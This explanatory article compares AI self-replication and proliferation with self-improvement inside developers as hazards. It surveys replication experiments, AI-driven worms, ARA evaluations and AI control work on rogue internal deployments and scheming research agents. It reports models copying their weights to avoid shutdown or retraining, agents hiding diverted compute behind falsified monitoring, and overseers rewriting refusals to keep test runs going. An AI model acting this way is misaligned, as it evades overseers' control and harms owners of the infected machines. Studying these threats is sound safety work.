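# AI self-improvement without proliferation, compared with self-replication as a hazard

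## What replication and self-improvement are, and why they are discussed together

Self-replication and self-improvement are two abilities that researchers and policymakers watch for in advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems. A system that replicates sets up working copies of itself. A system that improves itself makes itself more capable in general or builds a more capable successor. Either ability could leave people with less control over the system, and statements on AI safety often name the two together. They are separate, though, because a system can copy itself without becoming more capable, and it can become more capable without leaving the data centre where its developer runs it. What developers should guard and test for depends partly on which hazard is more serious and which is likely to come first.

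### Weights, compute, training and inference

The systems discussed here are mostly large language models, which learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next and can then write, plan and code. A model's weights are the long list of numbers it learns in training. Anyone with the weights and a suitable computer can run the model. A programmer can turn a model into an agent, which takes actions over many steps, by adding a scaffold. The scaffold is software that gives the model instructions and tools, runs the commands it writes and returns the results.

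Compute means processing power, counted in chips or in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps a chip performs. Training makes or changes a model, and inference runs a finished one. As a common rule of thumb, inference takes two operations per weight for each token (a word or piece of a word), and training takes six operations per weight for each token of training text. For a model with 14 billion weights trained on ten trillion tokens, producing one token takes about 28 billion operations. The training run took about 8.4 × 10²³, as much as producing thirty trillion tokens. A machine that can run a model may therefore have far too little compute to train a better one. However, fine-tuning, a short further round of training on a finished model, usually needs a small fraction of the original compute, and rewriting a scaffold needs hardly any.

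### Definitions and examples

**Replication** means that an AI system sets up another working copy of itself. In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) required the copy to run separately from the original, do everything the original does, and sit on a device the system could access. The system had to log in to that device, transfer its code and weights, install and start the model, and then start the agent software around it, called the scaffold. Eleven of 32 systems succeeded. The researchers mainly used models with downloadable weights, because an agent that reaches its model through a company's server can copy only its scaffold. If the company shuts the server down, both the original and the copy stop.

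**Proliferation** is the spread of such copies to machines outside the developer's control. Pan and colleagues built their test devices as lightweight virtual machines on their own physical server, so their experiment involved replication without proliferation. A leaked model would proliferate if it earned money from freelance work, rented a cloud server, installed itself there and repeated the process.

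**Self-exfiltration** is a narrower term for a model copying its own weights out of its developer's systems. Weights can also get out through theft by people or deliberate public release. Pan and colleagues report a laboratory case in which a system working on an unrelated task came across signs that people meant to shut it down, then copied itself to another device without being told to. Because this happened in the researchers' own testbed, the result is evidence about behaviour, not about whether a model could get its weights past a developer's security.

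**Self-improvement** means that a system raises its own general ability, or that of its successor, by changing weights, training, code or tools. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) tested agents on this kind of work by asking them to download LLaMA-7B, a small model from Meta, and fine-tune it to handle longer texts. The agents ran on GPT-4 and Claude, so success would have improved a different model from the one they ran on. If an agent running on LLaMA-7B fine-tuned its own weights in this way, that would be a modest case of self-improvement.

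**Recursive self-improvement** is self-improvement in which each gain makes the next one easier. For example, an AI system might find a better training method and use it to train a successor that finds the next method sooner. The reference article *Recursive Self-Improvement* contrasts this with steady, linear improvement by a system whose skill at improving itself stays the same.

Recursion alone does not guarantee runaway growth. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, illustrates this with a number from nuclear physics, though he says he is not arguing from the analogy. In a reactor, *k* is the average number of new neutrons that one neutron produces. Suppose each unit of improvement similarly leads to *k* further units. If *k* is below one, total improvement from a first gain *g* levels off at *g*/(1 − *k*), which is twice the first gain when *k* is one half.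 If *k* is above one, the gains keep growing. Yudkowsky favours the explosive case, but he also describes an "intelligence fizzle", in which exponentially greater effort yields only linear returns.

### Four combinations

The table classifies possible systems by whether they spread beyond their developer's control and whether their ability rises. It uses "spread" rather than "replication" because a developer can routinely run many copies of a model on its own machines.

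| | Ability stays fixed | Ability rises |
|---|---|---|
| **Stays under the developer's control** | Ordinary deployed model | System improving in place |
| **Spreads beyond the developer's control** | Self-copying model of fixed ability | System that spreads and improves |

An ordinary deployed model answers its users from the developer's servers. Its weights do not change between releases, and the developer can withdraw it.

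A model that can copy itself but not improve itself resembles a computer worm that can plan. It finds machines, pays for them or breaks into them, and starts copies that are as capable as the original. The harm it can do depends on how capable it was when it escaped, how many copies it can sustain, and whether people can find them all.

An AI system that improves itself without spreading might do AI research for its developer, on the developer's chips, with the results used in its next version. It could do this with the developer's full permission. Staff would still be able to physically switch it off, but they might not know they had a reason to.

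A system that replicates and improves itself would use the money and machines it gathered to make more copies and to make them more capable. Kinniment and colleagues imagine thousands or millions of copies running for years, fine-tuning themselves, writing better scaffolds and possibly training more advanced successors.

A system can also move from one category to another. In the fast scenario that Yudkowsky described in 2013, an AI improves itself by rewriting its software, or by buying or stealing access to far more hardware. An AI that sought more hardware could start by improving itself in place and end up running on other people's computers.

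### How the two ideas came together

The two ideas have different origins. In the late 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann asked whether a machine could replicate itself. Self-improvement entered the discussion through I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing. Good (1962) imagined educating a machine of at least Newton's ability, teaching it how it was built and asking it to design a larger and more economical one. The argument took its lasting form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), which defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

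In Good's argument, improvement happens when a machine designs a better successor, rather than within a single machine. This is a kind of reproduction, although it doesn't require the machine to escape or copy itself.

Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, used the term "seed AI" for a single system that works on its own design from a modest start. He distinguished weak from strong self-improvement. Human culture is weakly self-improving because knowledge makes further knowledge easier to acquire, while the brains doing the work stay much the same. A seed AI would be strongly self-improving because its improvements would also make it better at improving itself. Yudkowsky expected human programmers to do nearly all the early work. He gave copies little importance, suggesting that a project might never choose to divide its hardware among several AIs. The philosopher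 Nick Bostrom also used the term in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. It fits current language models imperfectly. They are neural networks, which *Recursive Self-Improvement* counts among the designs less suited to self-improvement because they were not built for it.

Principle 22 of the Future of Life Institute's 2017 *AI Principles*, which came out of a conference at Asilomar in California, covers both abilities. It calls for strict safety and control measures on systems that "recursively self-improve or self-replicate" in ways that could rapidly increase their "quality or quantity". Quality here corresponds to self-improvement and quantity to self-replication, so the two remain distinct.

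Kinniment and colleagues, at the testing organisation METR, then joined them in a measurable ability, autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA). A system is capable of ARA to the extent that it can do four things by itself:

- make money
- use money or other resources to obtain more computing power
- install its weights and scaffold on new systems and improve itself
- recognise a failing strategy and adopt another.

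Copying and improving are thus a single item on the list. Escape is not included because the researchers wanted a threshold that would still be useful if someone leaked or stole the weights, in which case the model would not need to escape.

ARA began as a standard for evaluating AI systems. Kinniment and colleagues reasoned that once a system can survive and multiply unaided, it becomes much harder to set an upper limit on the harm it might do, so developers should know how close their systems are to that point. They chose 12 tasks that they judged easier than ARA, ranging from finding a password in a file system to carrying out a complete phishing attack. An agent that failed these tasks was unlikely to be capable of ARA. The four agents they tested completed only the easiest tasks. The researchers concluded that these agents were far from ARA, but that the tests could not rule it out for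 the next generation. The models they tested date from 2023 and are now several generations old. When a model refused a task, a human overseer rewrote the refusal and let the run continue, because the study measured ability and not inclination, so a pass would not have been evidence that a system was disposed to replicate.

The pairing reached international policy in March 2024, at a Beijing meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which bring together scientists and governance experts from China and the West. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists five red lines. The first, "Autonomous Replication or Improvement", rules out AI systems that could copy or improve themselves unless people expressly agreed to it and helped. The ban covers both exact copies and new systems "of similar or greater abilities", which places copying and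 improving on a single scale that runs from an equal successor to a superior one. The newsletter AI Safety in China counted 24 signatories, among them the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao.

The wording does not distinguish by location. An unapproved copy or improvement would cross the line even if it stayed on the developer's own servers. IDAIS's later *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* asks developers to demonstrate to national authorities that their systems will not cross such lines. The World Economic Forum (2025) also cited the Beijing statement when discussing red lines, but gave unauthorised self-replication as an example without pairing it with improvement.

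### Reasons for the pairing, and their limits

Replication and self-improvement could both help a system with almost any task. More resources, more time in operation and greater skill are useful for many different ends, so a system might seek them even if nobody gave it such goals. Copying itself could let it keep running after the original is shut down, and improving itself could make it more skilled. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) stresses that this reasoning is conditional. Whether resources or continued operation are useful in this way depends on the system and its constraints, and not every capable AI must seek power.

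The reasoning also does not apply equally to replication and self-improvement. An exact copy has the same weights as the original and so presumably the same aims, but a retrained successor may have different ones. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, the legal scholar Peter Salib (2024) argues that the incentives for self-improvement are more complicated than the classic accounts of AI risk assume. A system could therefore have a reason to copy itself and a reason not to change its own design.

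Replication and self-improvement also draw on some of the same engineering skills. Copying a model and fine-tuning one both require an agent to configure servers, install software, handle large files of weights and recover from errors. In one of METR's tasks the agent had to set up an existing model on a rented server, and in another it had to fine-tune LLaMA-7B, with a cloud account provided both times. But copying is complete once an existing model runs somewhere else, whereas improvement requires the agent to find a change that makes the model better, and often the compute to carry it out. Some of the models that copied themselves in experiments by Pan and colleagues had only 14 billion weights and could run on a personal computer, so the ability to self-replicate is weak evidence at best of an ability to do AI research. J. S. Hall argued more generally that even if humans can build an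 AI equal to a human, and this AI can build another equal to itself, it does not follow that either can go on to improve itself without limit.

The third common element is loss of control. Sienicki and Sienicki express the problem as a gap, *G*(*t*) = *C*<sub>AI</sub>(*t*) − *C*<sub>control</sub>(*t*), between what AI systems can do at a given time and the capacity of people and institutions to understand, constrain and interrupt them. They offer the formula as shorthand, since neither quantity has an agreed measure, but it helps to separate the two hazards. Proliferation mainly reduces the control term, because the developer can no longer reach every copy, even if it knows exactly what each can do. Self-improvement mainly raises the capability term and makes earlier safety tests out of date, even if every copy remains within reach. A developer therefore needs ways to find and stop copies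 that have escaped, but if its system is improving in place, it needs to know how the system has changed and be willing to act.

### What each contributes to a catastrophe

Sienicki and Sienicki list capability and persistence as separate conditions for a catastrophe caused by an autonomous AI, along with autonomy, access, strategic competence and weak safeguards. Replication provides persistence, because shutting down one copy doesn't end the process when others are running in many places. It also provides numbers, which can make up for a lack of sophistication in some kinds of harm. Kinniment and colleagues give ransomware, blackmail and payments to human criminals as examples of "low-tech" threats that a large population of copies could carry out on a massive scale.

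Self-improvement makes a system more capable, and for some purposes more copies are a poor substitute for that. Yudkowsky observed in 2002 that six humans have a fair advantage over one human, while one human has a tremendous advantage over six chimpanzees. A million copies of a present system may never cause a catastrophe that depends on a scientific advance no present system can make. They might be enough for a catastrophe that depends on sustained fraud or intrusion, while a far more capable system might not be if its developer can switch it off tomorrow.

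## The case that improvement inside a developer is the graver hazard

Some researchers think self-improvement inside a developer is the graver hazard because of the resources a system would have there. A frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable models of its time, has huge amounts of compute, as well as private research code and experimental results. An escaped model would leave most of this behind. These researchers usually accept that an escaped model could do damage, but they doubt it could keep up with the newer models developers would go on building.

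Their argument is about misaligned systems, which pursue aims their developers did not intend. It has six premises:

1. An escaped system has to operate at the fringes of society, because people will try to find it and shut it down.
2. It has to fund itself, and the more it spends, the harder it is to avoid the attention of law enforcement and the public.
3. To stay relevant, it has to improve about as fast as the frontier developers do.
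4. It has to manage this with far less compute than they have.
5. Developers will meanwhile give sensitive work, including AI research, to millions of other models, some of which may also be misaligned.
6. A misaligned model doing that work already has the compute, the code, the experimental results and a part in the next training run.

They conclude that, at roughly human levels of ability, a misaligned model is more dangerous inside a developer than after it escapes. Their premises also suggest that the internal hazard is more likely to arise, since a company would deliberately put a model to work on AI research, while a model would have to get past the company's security to escape.

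### Richard Ngo's reply on autonomous replication

The AI researcher Richard Ngo made most of this argument in 2024, in reply to an essay that described autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA) as a point of no return, after which nobody could get rid of the copies. Ngo didn't find ARA a convincing account of how AI would lead to catastrophe, because escaped models would constantly have to evade detection and would have to match the leading companies' rate of self-improvement with a fraction of the compute. He was more concerned about the models that people would deliberately deploy in the meantime for sensitive tasks such as recursive self-improvement.

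He made an exception for superintelligent systems, which far surpass people in almost every field. He thought they could hide, fund themselves and keep improving all at once, and that ARA by such systems would be "pretty terrible". For models in the broad human range or slightly above it, which his argument covered, he considered ARA overrated compared with threats that involve subverting important human institutions. The exception does little to weaken the case for ranking internal improvement first, because a system has to become superintelligent somewhere, and if Ngo is right about compute, that would most likely happen inside a developer before any escape.

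Ngo also explained why researchers test for ARA if it is a poor threat model. He said they introduced it mainly as a benchmark, because it roughly tracks other dangers and is easier to measure, and people later lost sight of that. Ngo said Paul Christiano, who founded the organisation in which METR began, had told him he regretted how far people treated ARA as a threat model in its own right. This is Ngo's account of a conversation, but it fits the purpose Kinniment and colleagues gave for their tests.

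One respondent defended ARA as a benchmark, arguing that a model incapable of it is unlikely to be directly dangerous. Ngo agreed that ruling out ARA would rule out most danger, but said this was only because ARA is such a low bar. He first said most people could do tasks like buying compute, then conceded that ARA would probably take a decent software engineer. He thought more plausible threats involve expert or superhuman hacking, so a model could pass the ARA tests long before it posed such a threat.

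Others questioned whether people could shut down escaped models. Chips are sold all over the world with few checks on buyers, and a network of small, separate groups of agents could be as hard to eliminate as an insurgency. Ngo thought it would be hard to stop agents from committing crimes but relatively easy to stop them from paying for compute. The respondent who most strongly doubted that shutdown would work did not claim that escaped agents could get even 5% of the world's AI chips, or enough to compete with a well-funded company. A population of agents could therefore survive for years without keeping pace with the frontier.

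### What happens if developers slow down

Escaped models have to improve quickly to keep up only if developers' models are improving quickly. If developers paused because their models had begun to look dangerous, an escaped model could continue to improve and catch up. Ngo answered that a world able to pause AI development could also throttle escaped agents. He compared the situation to a race between the United States and China for a weapon far more destructive than nuclear weapons. North Korea's weapons programme might matter in some circumstances, but it would keep falling further behind, and the political will to stop the main race would be enough to stop North Korea too.

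The analogy is imperfect because China can put pressure on North Korea's government and territory, while an escaped system may have no known location or sponsor. One respondent thought escaped agents might be considerably harder to cut off than companies are to slow down, since companies have human employees who make them easier to track. The respondent guessed that powerful AIs at large could make a serious attempt at a slowdown 20% less likely to work. Neither side had evidence that could settle the matter.

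The same issue affects Ryan Greenblatt's ranking in *Prioritizing threats for AI control*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. In a rogue internal deployment, AI agents run on the developer's own machines without human knowledge or permission. Greenblatt ranks this above self-exfiltration, in which a model escapes to run elsewhere, because an escaped model would probably have much less compute and no privileged access to the company's work. He adds that an escaped model might still make a pause unworkable, with potentially lethal results. If a pause of more than five years seemed likely, he might move self-exfiltration from third to second on his list, still below rogue internal deployment.

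### The 2026 restatement and its forecast

The argument resurfaced in 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Adaptive Agentic Worms Are Here*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Derelict, warned about a laboratory study in which AI agents had spread through a test network like a computer worm. A reply posted the next day restated Ngo's case and added figures on compute. It estimated that frontier companies already used a double-digit percentage of all AI compute and might use more than half within a few years. It argued that an escaped frontier model might obtain some compute and even fine-tune itself, but would have several orders of magnitude less for training than those companies. The model would also face millions or billions of similar models already in use, many working on computer security.

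The reply also argued that frontier models run efficiently only on certain hardware, which is valuable enough for its owners to guard. If agents openly took over a data centre, the owner would probably turn it off, reset everything and restart. Agents that took only 1% of the compute and falsified the monitoring signals might last longer, but the need to stay hidden would limit what they could do.

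On this basis, the author tentatively forecast that rogue agents would never hold more than 1% of total AI inference compute. The author also expected that they would not advance the frontier of model capabilities or increase existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a permanent loss of human control). The author gave no calculation for the 1% figure, so it is mainly an indication of the author's confidence.

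The author said the forecast could fail if frontier companies neglected cybersecurity, tested their infrastructure poorly or did not actively look for hidden threats. It could also fail if something prevented them from deploying their best models, because escaped agents would then face weaker defences and weaker economic competition.

The author acknowledged that companies had already set up and isolated much of their training compute negligently in early 2026, and blamed this for the Hugging Face incident. This negligence weakens the forecast, but it does not show that escape is the graver hazard, because poor security inside a frontier company helps misaligned models that stay as well as those that try to escape.

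The author told critics that the forecast was mostly about models below the frontier, and thought the most realistic route to a takeover of the world's AI compute would start with a model still in training that was already better than any other. It would seize the cluster it was training on, then the rest of its company's compute, and then most of the world's. The final stage would be proliferation on a vast scale, but the model would have gained its advantage inside a developer.

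### Whether an escaped model could support itself

The premise about funding is weaker than the one about compute. *The Agentic Clusterfuck*, a 2026 essay, describes an imagined open-source agent that can earn more than it costs to run. One commenter objected that the agent would have to compete with companies that get compute, storage and electricity more cheaply, so any firm could start a new worker for less than the independent agent would need to keep itself running. Turning to crime might not help, since cartels and hostile intelligence agencies could run their own agents with similar advantages.

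This objection has two problems. Companies have to recover the cost of training their models, but an escaped model does not, so it might be able to charge less. It might also steal its compute, as a worm running on hacked computers does, in which case the companies' lower costs would not matter.

A self-replicating AI running on stolen computers would still need to keep pace with the leading companies. The least guarded computers are mostly ordinary machines, which can run small models but are poorly suited to training large ones. A commenter on *Adaptive Agentic Worms Are Here* expected worms to cause serious trouble on the worst-secured networks, but considered the risk negligible compared with that of the research under way at those companies. Another commenter worried more about highly motivated self-replicators than about automated AI researchers, because a population of competing replicators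 might evolve unpredictably. They disagree partly about whether a system needs frontier ability to cause a catastrophe or could do so through ordinary hacking on a large scale.

### Sanctioned and hidden loops

Self-improvement inside a developer could take two forms. In a **sanctioned loop**, the developer has a model do AI research and uses the results to build the next model, without realising that the first model is misaligned. In a **hidden loop**, agents secretly divert some of the developer's compute to unapproved research. The table compares both with an escaped model.

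| | Sanctioned loop | Hidden loop | Escaped model |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Compute** | All that the developer gives to the research | A share small enough to go unnoticed | What it can buy or steal |
| **Code and results** | Supplied for the work | As far as its permissions reach | What it took with it |
| **Next training run** | Helps to design and run it | Could tamper with it, given access | No direct access |
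| **Supervision** | Staff oversee the work but misjudge the model | None while it stays hidden | None, though people may be hunting for it |

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from Apollo Research, examines internal deployment, in which a company makes an AI system available only within its own organisation. It considers a company that unknowingly uses a scheming system, one that covertly and strategically pursues misaligned goals, to automate its AI research or even to replace its safety researchers. The system's authorised work would give it access and resources, so it would not have to break in anywhere.

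Stix and colleagues expect the most advanced systems to be used inside companies first, and some of them only there. A company has a strong reason to automate AI research because researchers are its scarcest and most valuable workers, and it may prefer to keep its best system away from competitors. They acknowledge that very little is publicly known about how companies use their systems internally. They therefore base their scenario mainly on incentives and expected capabilities, not on evidence that a company has already put a scheming system in this position.

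Supervision would still restrict a misaligned model that a developer had authorised to help build its successor. People would choose many of its projects, review its results and decide whether to use them. The model would have to work well enough to keep its role while also steering the successor towards its own aims, for example by tampering with the training data. If it only made the successor more capable, the developer might get a better model whose aims were no worse.

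A hidden loop would avoid this supervision but would have less compute. In the most severe case that Redwood Research considers, unmonitored agents use a large share of the company's compute, such as a quarter, and can alter any program running in the data centre. They could do their own AI research, plan how to gain power, and sabotage the company's work on alignment, the effort to give AI systems the aims people intend. If the company had a fifth of the world's AI compute, a quarter of that would give the agents 5% of the total. This is five times the 2026 forecast's limit for rogue agents, although that forecast counts only inference compute.

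Greenblatt thinks such a large diversion is most plausible once AI systems do most AI research on their own, because staff would then know much less about what the systems were doing. He considers it quite unclear whether severe hidden deployments are feasible. According to the podcaster Robert Wiblin, METR found in 2026 that models had the means, motive and opportunity to start "minimal rogue deployments" at all four companies it studied, but a minimal deployment is far less than control of a quarter of a company's compute.

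Distinguishing sanctioned loops from hidden ones exposes a weakness in the general argument, because neither starts out with both a developer's full resources and freedom from supervision. Like an escaped model, agents in a hidden loop have to avoid discovery, and they can use only as much compute as they can conceal. The two loops could become more alike as automation increases. If staff no longer understand the research they approve, a sanctioned loop has little effective supervision, and the models running it would be well placed to start a hidden one.

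### Whether an off switch is enough

One objection to this argument is that people can switch off a system that runs in one place, but perhaps not one whose copies have spread. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 467*, quotes the study of AI-driven worms, in which the worm had no central point that anyone could take offline to stop it. When one copy failed against a difficult target, others tried different approaches.

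More compute for the internal system does not remove this difference, but it makes the timing of the shutdown very important, because the system could do more before anyone discovered it. Staff would not know there was anything to switch off if the loop were hidden, and if it were sanctioned, they would see the system as a productive part of their research. According to *Adaptive Agentic Worms Are Here*, about 700 agents took part in the Hugging Face attack, each with a fixed allowance of tokens, and each stopped working when its allowance ran out. Nobody had to hunt for surviving copies, but the agents had already broken into another company.

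A company that relied on a model for most of its research would also lose much of its ability to do research if it shut the model down. If a competitor was close behind or an escaped copy was gaining power, the company might keep using a model it knew to be misaligned because it could not work quickly enough without it.

Switching off a model does not undo the work it has done. Code it wrote may still be running, and training data it produced may have shaped a successor. To recover, the developer would have to work out which results to trust and perhaps retrain from a version made before the tampering began. The model might also have used its position to copy its weights elsewhere, although upload limits could make this difficult.

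The off switch is therefore more useful against hidden loops than against sanctioned ones. A company that finds a hidden loop has no commercial reason to keep it running. To shut down a sanctioned loop, the company would have to stop work it values, possibly on uncertain evidence, and then decide what to do about successors the model had already helped build.

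## The case that copies at large are the graver hazard

Researchers who rank proliferation first can accept that an escaped model would have far less compute than a frontier developer. They argue that copies running on other people's machines could do lasting damage with the ability they already had, and that people might never manage to remove them all. A company can switch off its own servers, but once copies have spread, nobody controls all the machines, and perhaps nobody knows where they are.

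### The point of no return

Ngo was answering *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation* (Segerie, 2024), which considers an open-source or leaked model that earns enough to pay for its own survival and reproduction, and adapts well enough to avoid detection and shutdown. Segerie argues that if renting a GPU, the type of chip that runs most large AI models, costs a dollar an hour, a model that reliably earns more than that can pay for itself and spend the surplus on copies. He expects the number of copies to level off at some point, but thinks they could remain in circulation like an endemic virus.

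By then, he argues, it would probably be too late to get rid of them. People would already have shared the weights over file-sharing networks, where nobody can delete them. Restarting every cloud provider's machines would not be enough, because an agent lying dormant on a single private computer could spread again, and anyone with the weights could restart the model. Shutting down the internet would eventually starve cities, since the world's logistics depend on it.

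Segerie estimates a 60% chance of an irreversible process and a gradual loss of control if a model reaches full adaptation, including the ability to hide and to resist shutdown. He presents this as a personal judgement and gives no calculation. Part of his reasoning is that selection among the surviving copies would favour self-preservation. He thinks people could probably stop early versions that adapt poorly, if those versions became disruptive enough, and he does not expect the first capable agents to cause extinction. In May 2024 he thought such agents might be anywhere from six months to five years away.

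Some of the irreversibility Segerie describes already exists, because nobody can recall an open-weight model once its developer has released the weights for anyone to download. But weights do nothing until someone runs them, so his conclusion requires that running copies keep finding machines and money. One respondent doubted they would find the money, because competition from companies running similar agents would leave them no surplus.

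If Segerie is right, precautions have to come before the first escape, because no one would get to learn from a failure and try again. He therefore wants a nonproliferation treaty to be one of the first priorities of AI safety. A developer that loses control of a model on its own servers may get a second chance, unless the model has already done irreversible damage.

### Finding and removing every copy

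One of Ngo's respondents claimed, more narrowly than Segerie, that rogue agents of roughly human ability might be hard to shut down completely even if the whole world tried. Checks on chip buyers are lax, and the respondent noted that agents with money could also pay people to buy GPUs for them. If some countries tightened their rules, others might keep theirs loose to attract AI talent. A participant in the same discussion had rented three servers the week before, each with eight H100s (Nvidia data-centre GPUs), without any identity check.

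A frontier model may be too large for one such server, so another participant estimated whether 20 of them could run it together over a fast data-centre connection. The estimate assumed a model with ten trillion weights, of which a quarter are active for any one token:

- Each token requires about 32 kilobytes of data to pass from one server to the next. A link carrying one gigabyte a second could therefore handle about 30,000 tokens a second, or perhaps 15,000 in practice.
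- At two operations per active weight, a token takes 5 × 10¹² operations, or 2.5 × 10¹¹ on each of the 20 servers.
- At 15,000 tokens a second, each server performs 3.75 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, which is about 20–25% of its capacity.

The participant called the connection speed borderline. An escaped frontier model could run on rented machines under these assumptions, though inefficiently. The estimate covers only inference, so it is not evidence that the model could train a better one.

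The respondent who thought eradication would be difficult still expected the agents' position to worsen as chipmakers handled newer chips more carefully. In the respondent's view, survival alone would not let the agents take over or even cause significant damage. For that, they would probably need to be much more capable, have far more resources, or already have a role in something like the military. The respondent also declined to defend the idea that "somewhat dumb" agents replicating their way to a massive disaster should be a key threat model.

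Ngo replied that agents with more labour available would be easier to detect and shut down. If so, a population might have to stay small to survive, which would limit the harm it could do.

A system inside a company may not have a single off switch either. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), the strongest AI systems run across many computers, so companies are trying several layers of defence that detect suspicious behaviour, stop agents and cut off their resources. OpenAI wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". A company can set up such procedures because it has authority over all the machines involved, but it has no authority over a stranger's computer.

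Some agents at large would still depend on a company's servers to run their model, and the company could cut them off. One commenter expected this to limit the first wave of self-replicating agents, because open-weight models were still poor at long tasks and only a few providers had better ones. The commenter agreed that control would become much harder once there were many kinds of agents, some able to fall back on a local model.

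### Harm without greater ability

Ordinary computer worms show how much harm a self-copying program can do without any intelligence. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, recall that in 2017 the WannaCry worm encrypted hundreds of thousands of systems within days and disrupted Britain's National Health Service. NotPetya caused more than $10 billion in damage later that year. Each carried a fixed set of attacks, so defenders could stop it by closing a known set of flaws, and a patch for the flaw both exploited had been available for months. Closing known flaws might not stop a worm driven by a language model, which can change its approach.

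One reader of Segerie's essay thought that agents capable of autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA) could cause a digital disaster on the scale of a major solar flare. Banks might fail, and people might stop trusting any computer that had been online. The reader did not think this would lead directly to an overall loss of control unless robots were also widespread.

This harm is severe, but it differs in kind from the permanent loss of human control that most concerns people who rank internal improvement as the graver hazard. A population of weak copies could be more likely than internal improvement to cause large economic losses but less likely to cause extinction. Which hazard counts as graver therefore depends partly on which outcome people are trying to prevent.

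### Experiments on replication

*RepliBench*, published in 2025 by Black, Stickland and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, tests the abilities that replication requires. It divides them into obtaining resources, getting model weights out, installing copies and keeping them running for long periods, and covers them with 86 tasks in 20 families. The best of the five frontier models tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 families when it had ten attempts at each task and needed to succeed only once. On the hardest versions of the tasks, it scored above 50% in nine families. This measure is generous, because a model that succeeds in 7% of independent attempts has about an even chance of at least one success in ten.

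The models could start cloud servers and copy weights past simple security, but they struggled to pass identity checks and set up lasting copies. Black and colleagues concluded that none of the models posed a credible threat of self-replication at the time. They tested the steps separately, so they could not tell whether a model could complete the whole sequence.

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) cites later figures from the institute, in which the success rate on self-replication rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. The institute saw no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its evaluations, but other researchers have induced such behaviour under special conditions. In one experiment, Claude 3 Opus copied out its weights in 35–80% of trials after training on documents indicating that it would be retrained to comply with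 harmful requests, compared with 0.5% in a control condition.

Air and colleagues, at the safety organisation Palisade Research, then tested the whole sequence. They told an agent to break into a server and set up a copy of a model and its scaffold there. A run succeeded if the copy answered requests. The table gives results for some of the models on the first target.

| Model | Weights it copied | Success, excluding refusals | Success, all runs |
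|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen's | 2 of 36 (6%) | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen's | 29 of 36 (81%) | 29 of 40 (72%) |
| GPT-5 | Qwen's | 0 of 47 (0%) | 0 of 50 (0%) |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen's | 12 of 36 (33%) | 12 of 82 (15%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Its own | 9 of 47 (19%) | 9 of 124 (7%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 16 of 48 (33%) | 16 of 59 (27%) |

The Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights, so they installed Qwen, an open-weight model, instead. Their scores measure skill at breaking in and installing a model. Only the runs in which Qwen installed a copy of itself count as self-replication. Excluding refusals is reasonable in a test of ability, since anyone with an open-weight model can remove its safety training. For an unmodified model, the success rate over all runs, including refusals, is the better guide. These models date from early 2026 or before,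 and newer ones may do better.

Air and colleagues also tested whether a copy could make further copies. In a single demonstration, they gave Qwen3.6-27B one instruction on a server in Canada, and it spread to servers in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help. In repeated tests with the larger Qwen model, the success rate fell from 19% on the first target to 9% on the second and 6% on the third, again excluding refusals. The targets differed, so the fall does not necessarily mean that the copies were less capable.

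Guan and colleagues at the University of Toronto built a worm that used an open-weight model small enough to run on one GPU. They released it 15 times, for seven days each, into a larger, isolated network of 33 machines that included servers, Windows computers and small connected devices. On average it gained elevated access to 23.1 machines and installed working copies on 20.4, or 61.8% of the network. They also state that the worm exploited 73.8% of the network, but 23.1 out of 33 is 70%. The higher figure matches 23.1 as a share of the 31.3 machines on which the worm had correctly identified a weakness.

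Copies on machines with a suitable GPU ran the model there, while copies on smaller devices sent their queries to an infected machine that had one. The worm had no central server, but disconnecting the infected GPU machines would presumably have disabled many of the copies on smaller devices. Some runs reached seven generations of copies. Growth was roughly linear at first and then slowed, and the worm took about five days to reach half the network.

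The agent's success depended partly on specialised tools, which Guan and colleagues gave it because it had repeatedly made errors when installing itself. With these tools, it installed a working copy of itself on 88% of the machines it had broken into. It could also use information newer than its training. Given public advisories, it gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts on three machines whose flaws had become public only in 2026.

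### Attackers and defenders

*Adaptive Agentic Worms Are Here* treated the Toronto study as a warning, and the discussion that followed was partly about whether attackers or defenders would have the advantage. A worm only needs to be good at spreading, and it can target the weakest machines it finds. It does not have to do AI research or outwit a frontier developer. One commenter guessed that a worm carrying a library of known attacks could already defeat at least half of organisations in the United States, but cited no evidence.

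Guan and colleagues point out that once a worm runs on its victims' computers, each new infection costs the attacker nothing, while the victims still have to pay for defence. The commenter thought a worm that captured 100,000 advanced GPUs might complete four attacks a minute on the scale of the Hugging Face incident. That figure rests on the untested assumption that purpose-built agents could do the same work at least 20 times more cheaply than OpenAI's agents did.

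Those who doubt the danger expect defenders to have more compute and stronger models, which they could use to find weaknesses before a worm does. Guan and colleagues suggest adapting their own system for this purpose. But someone has to test and install each repair. Organisations with old equipment and few security staff may be the slowest to benefit, and a worm would probably reach them first.

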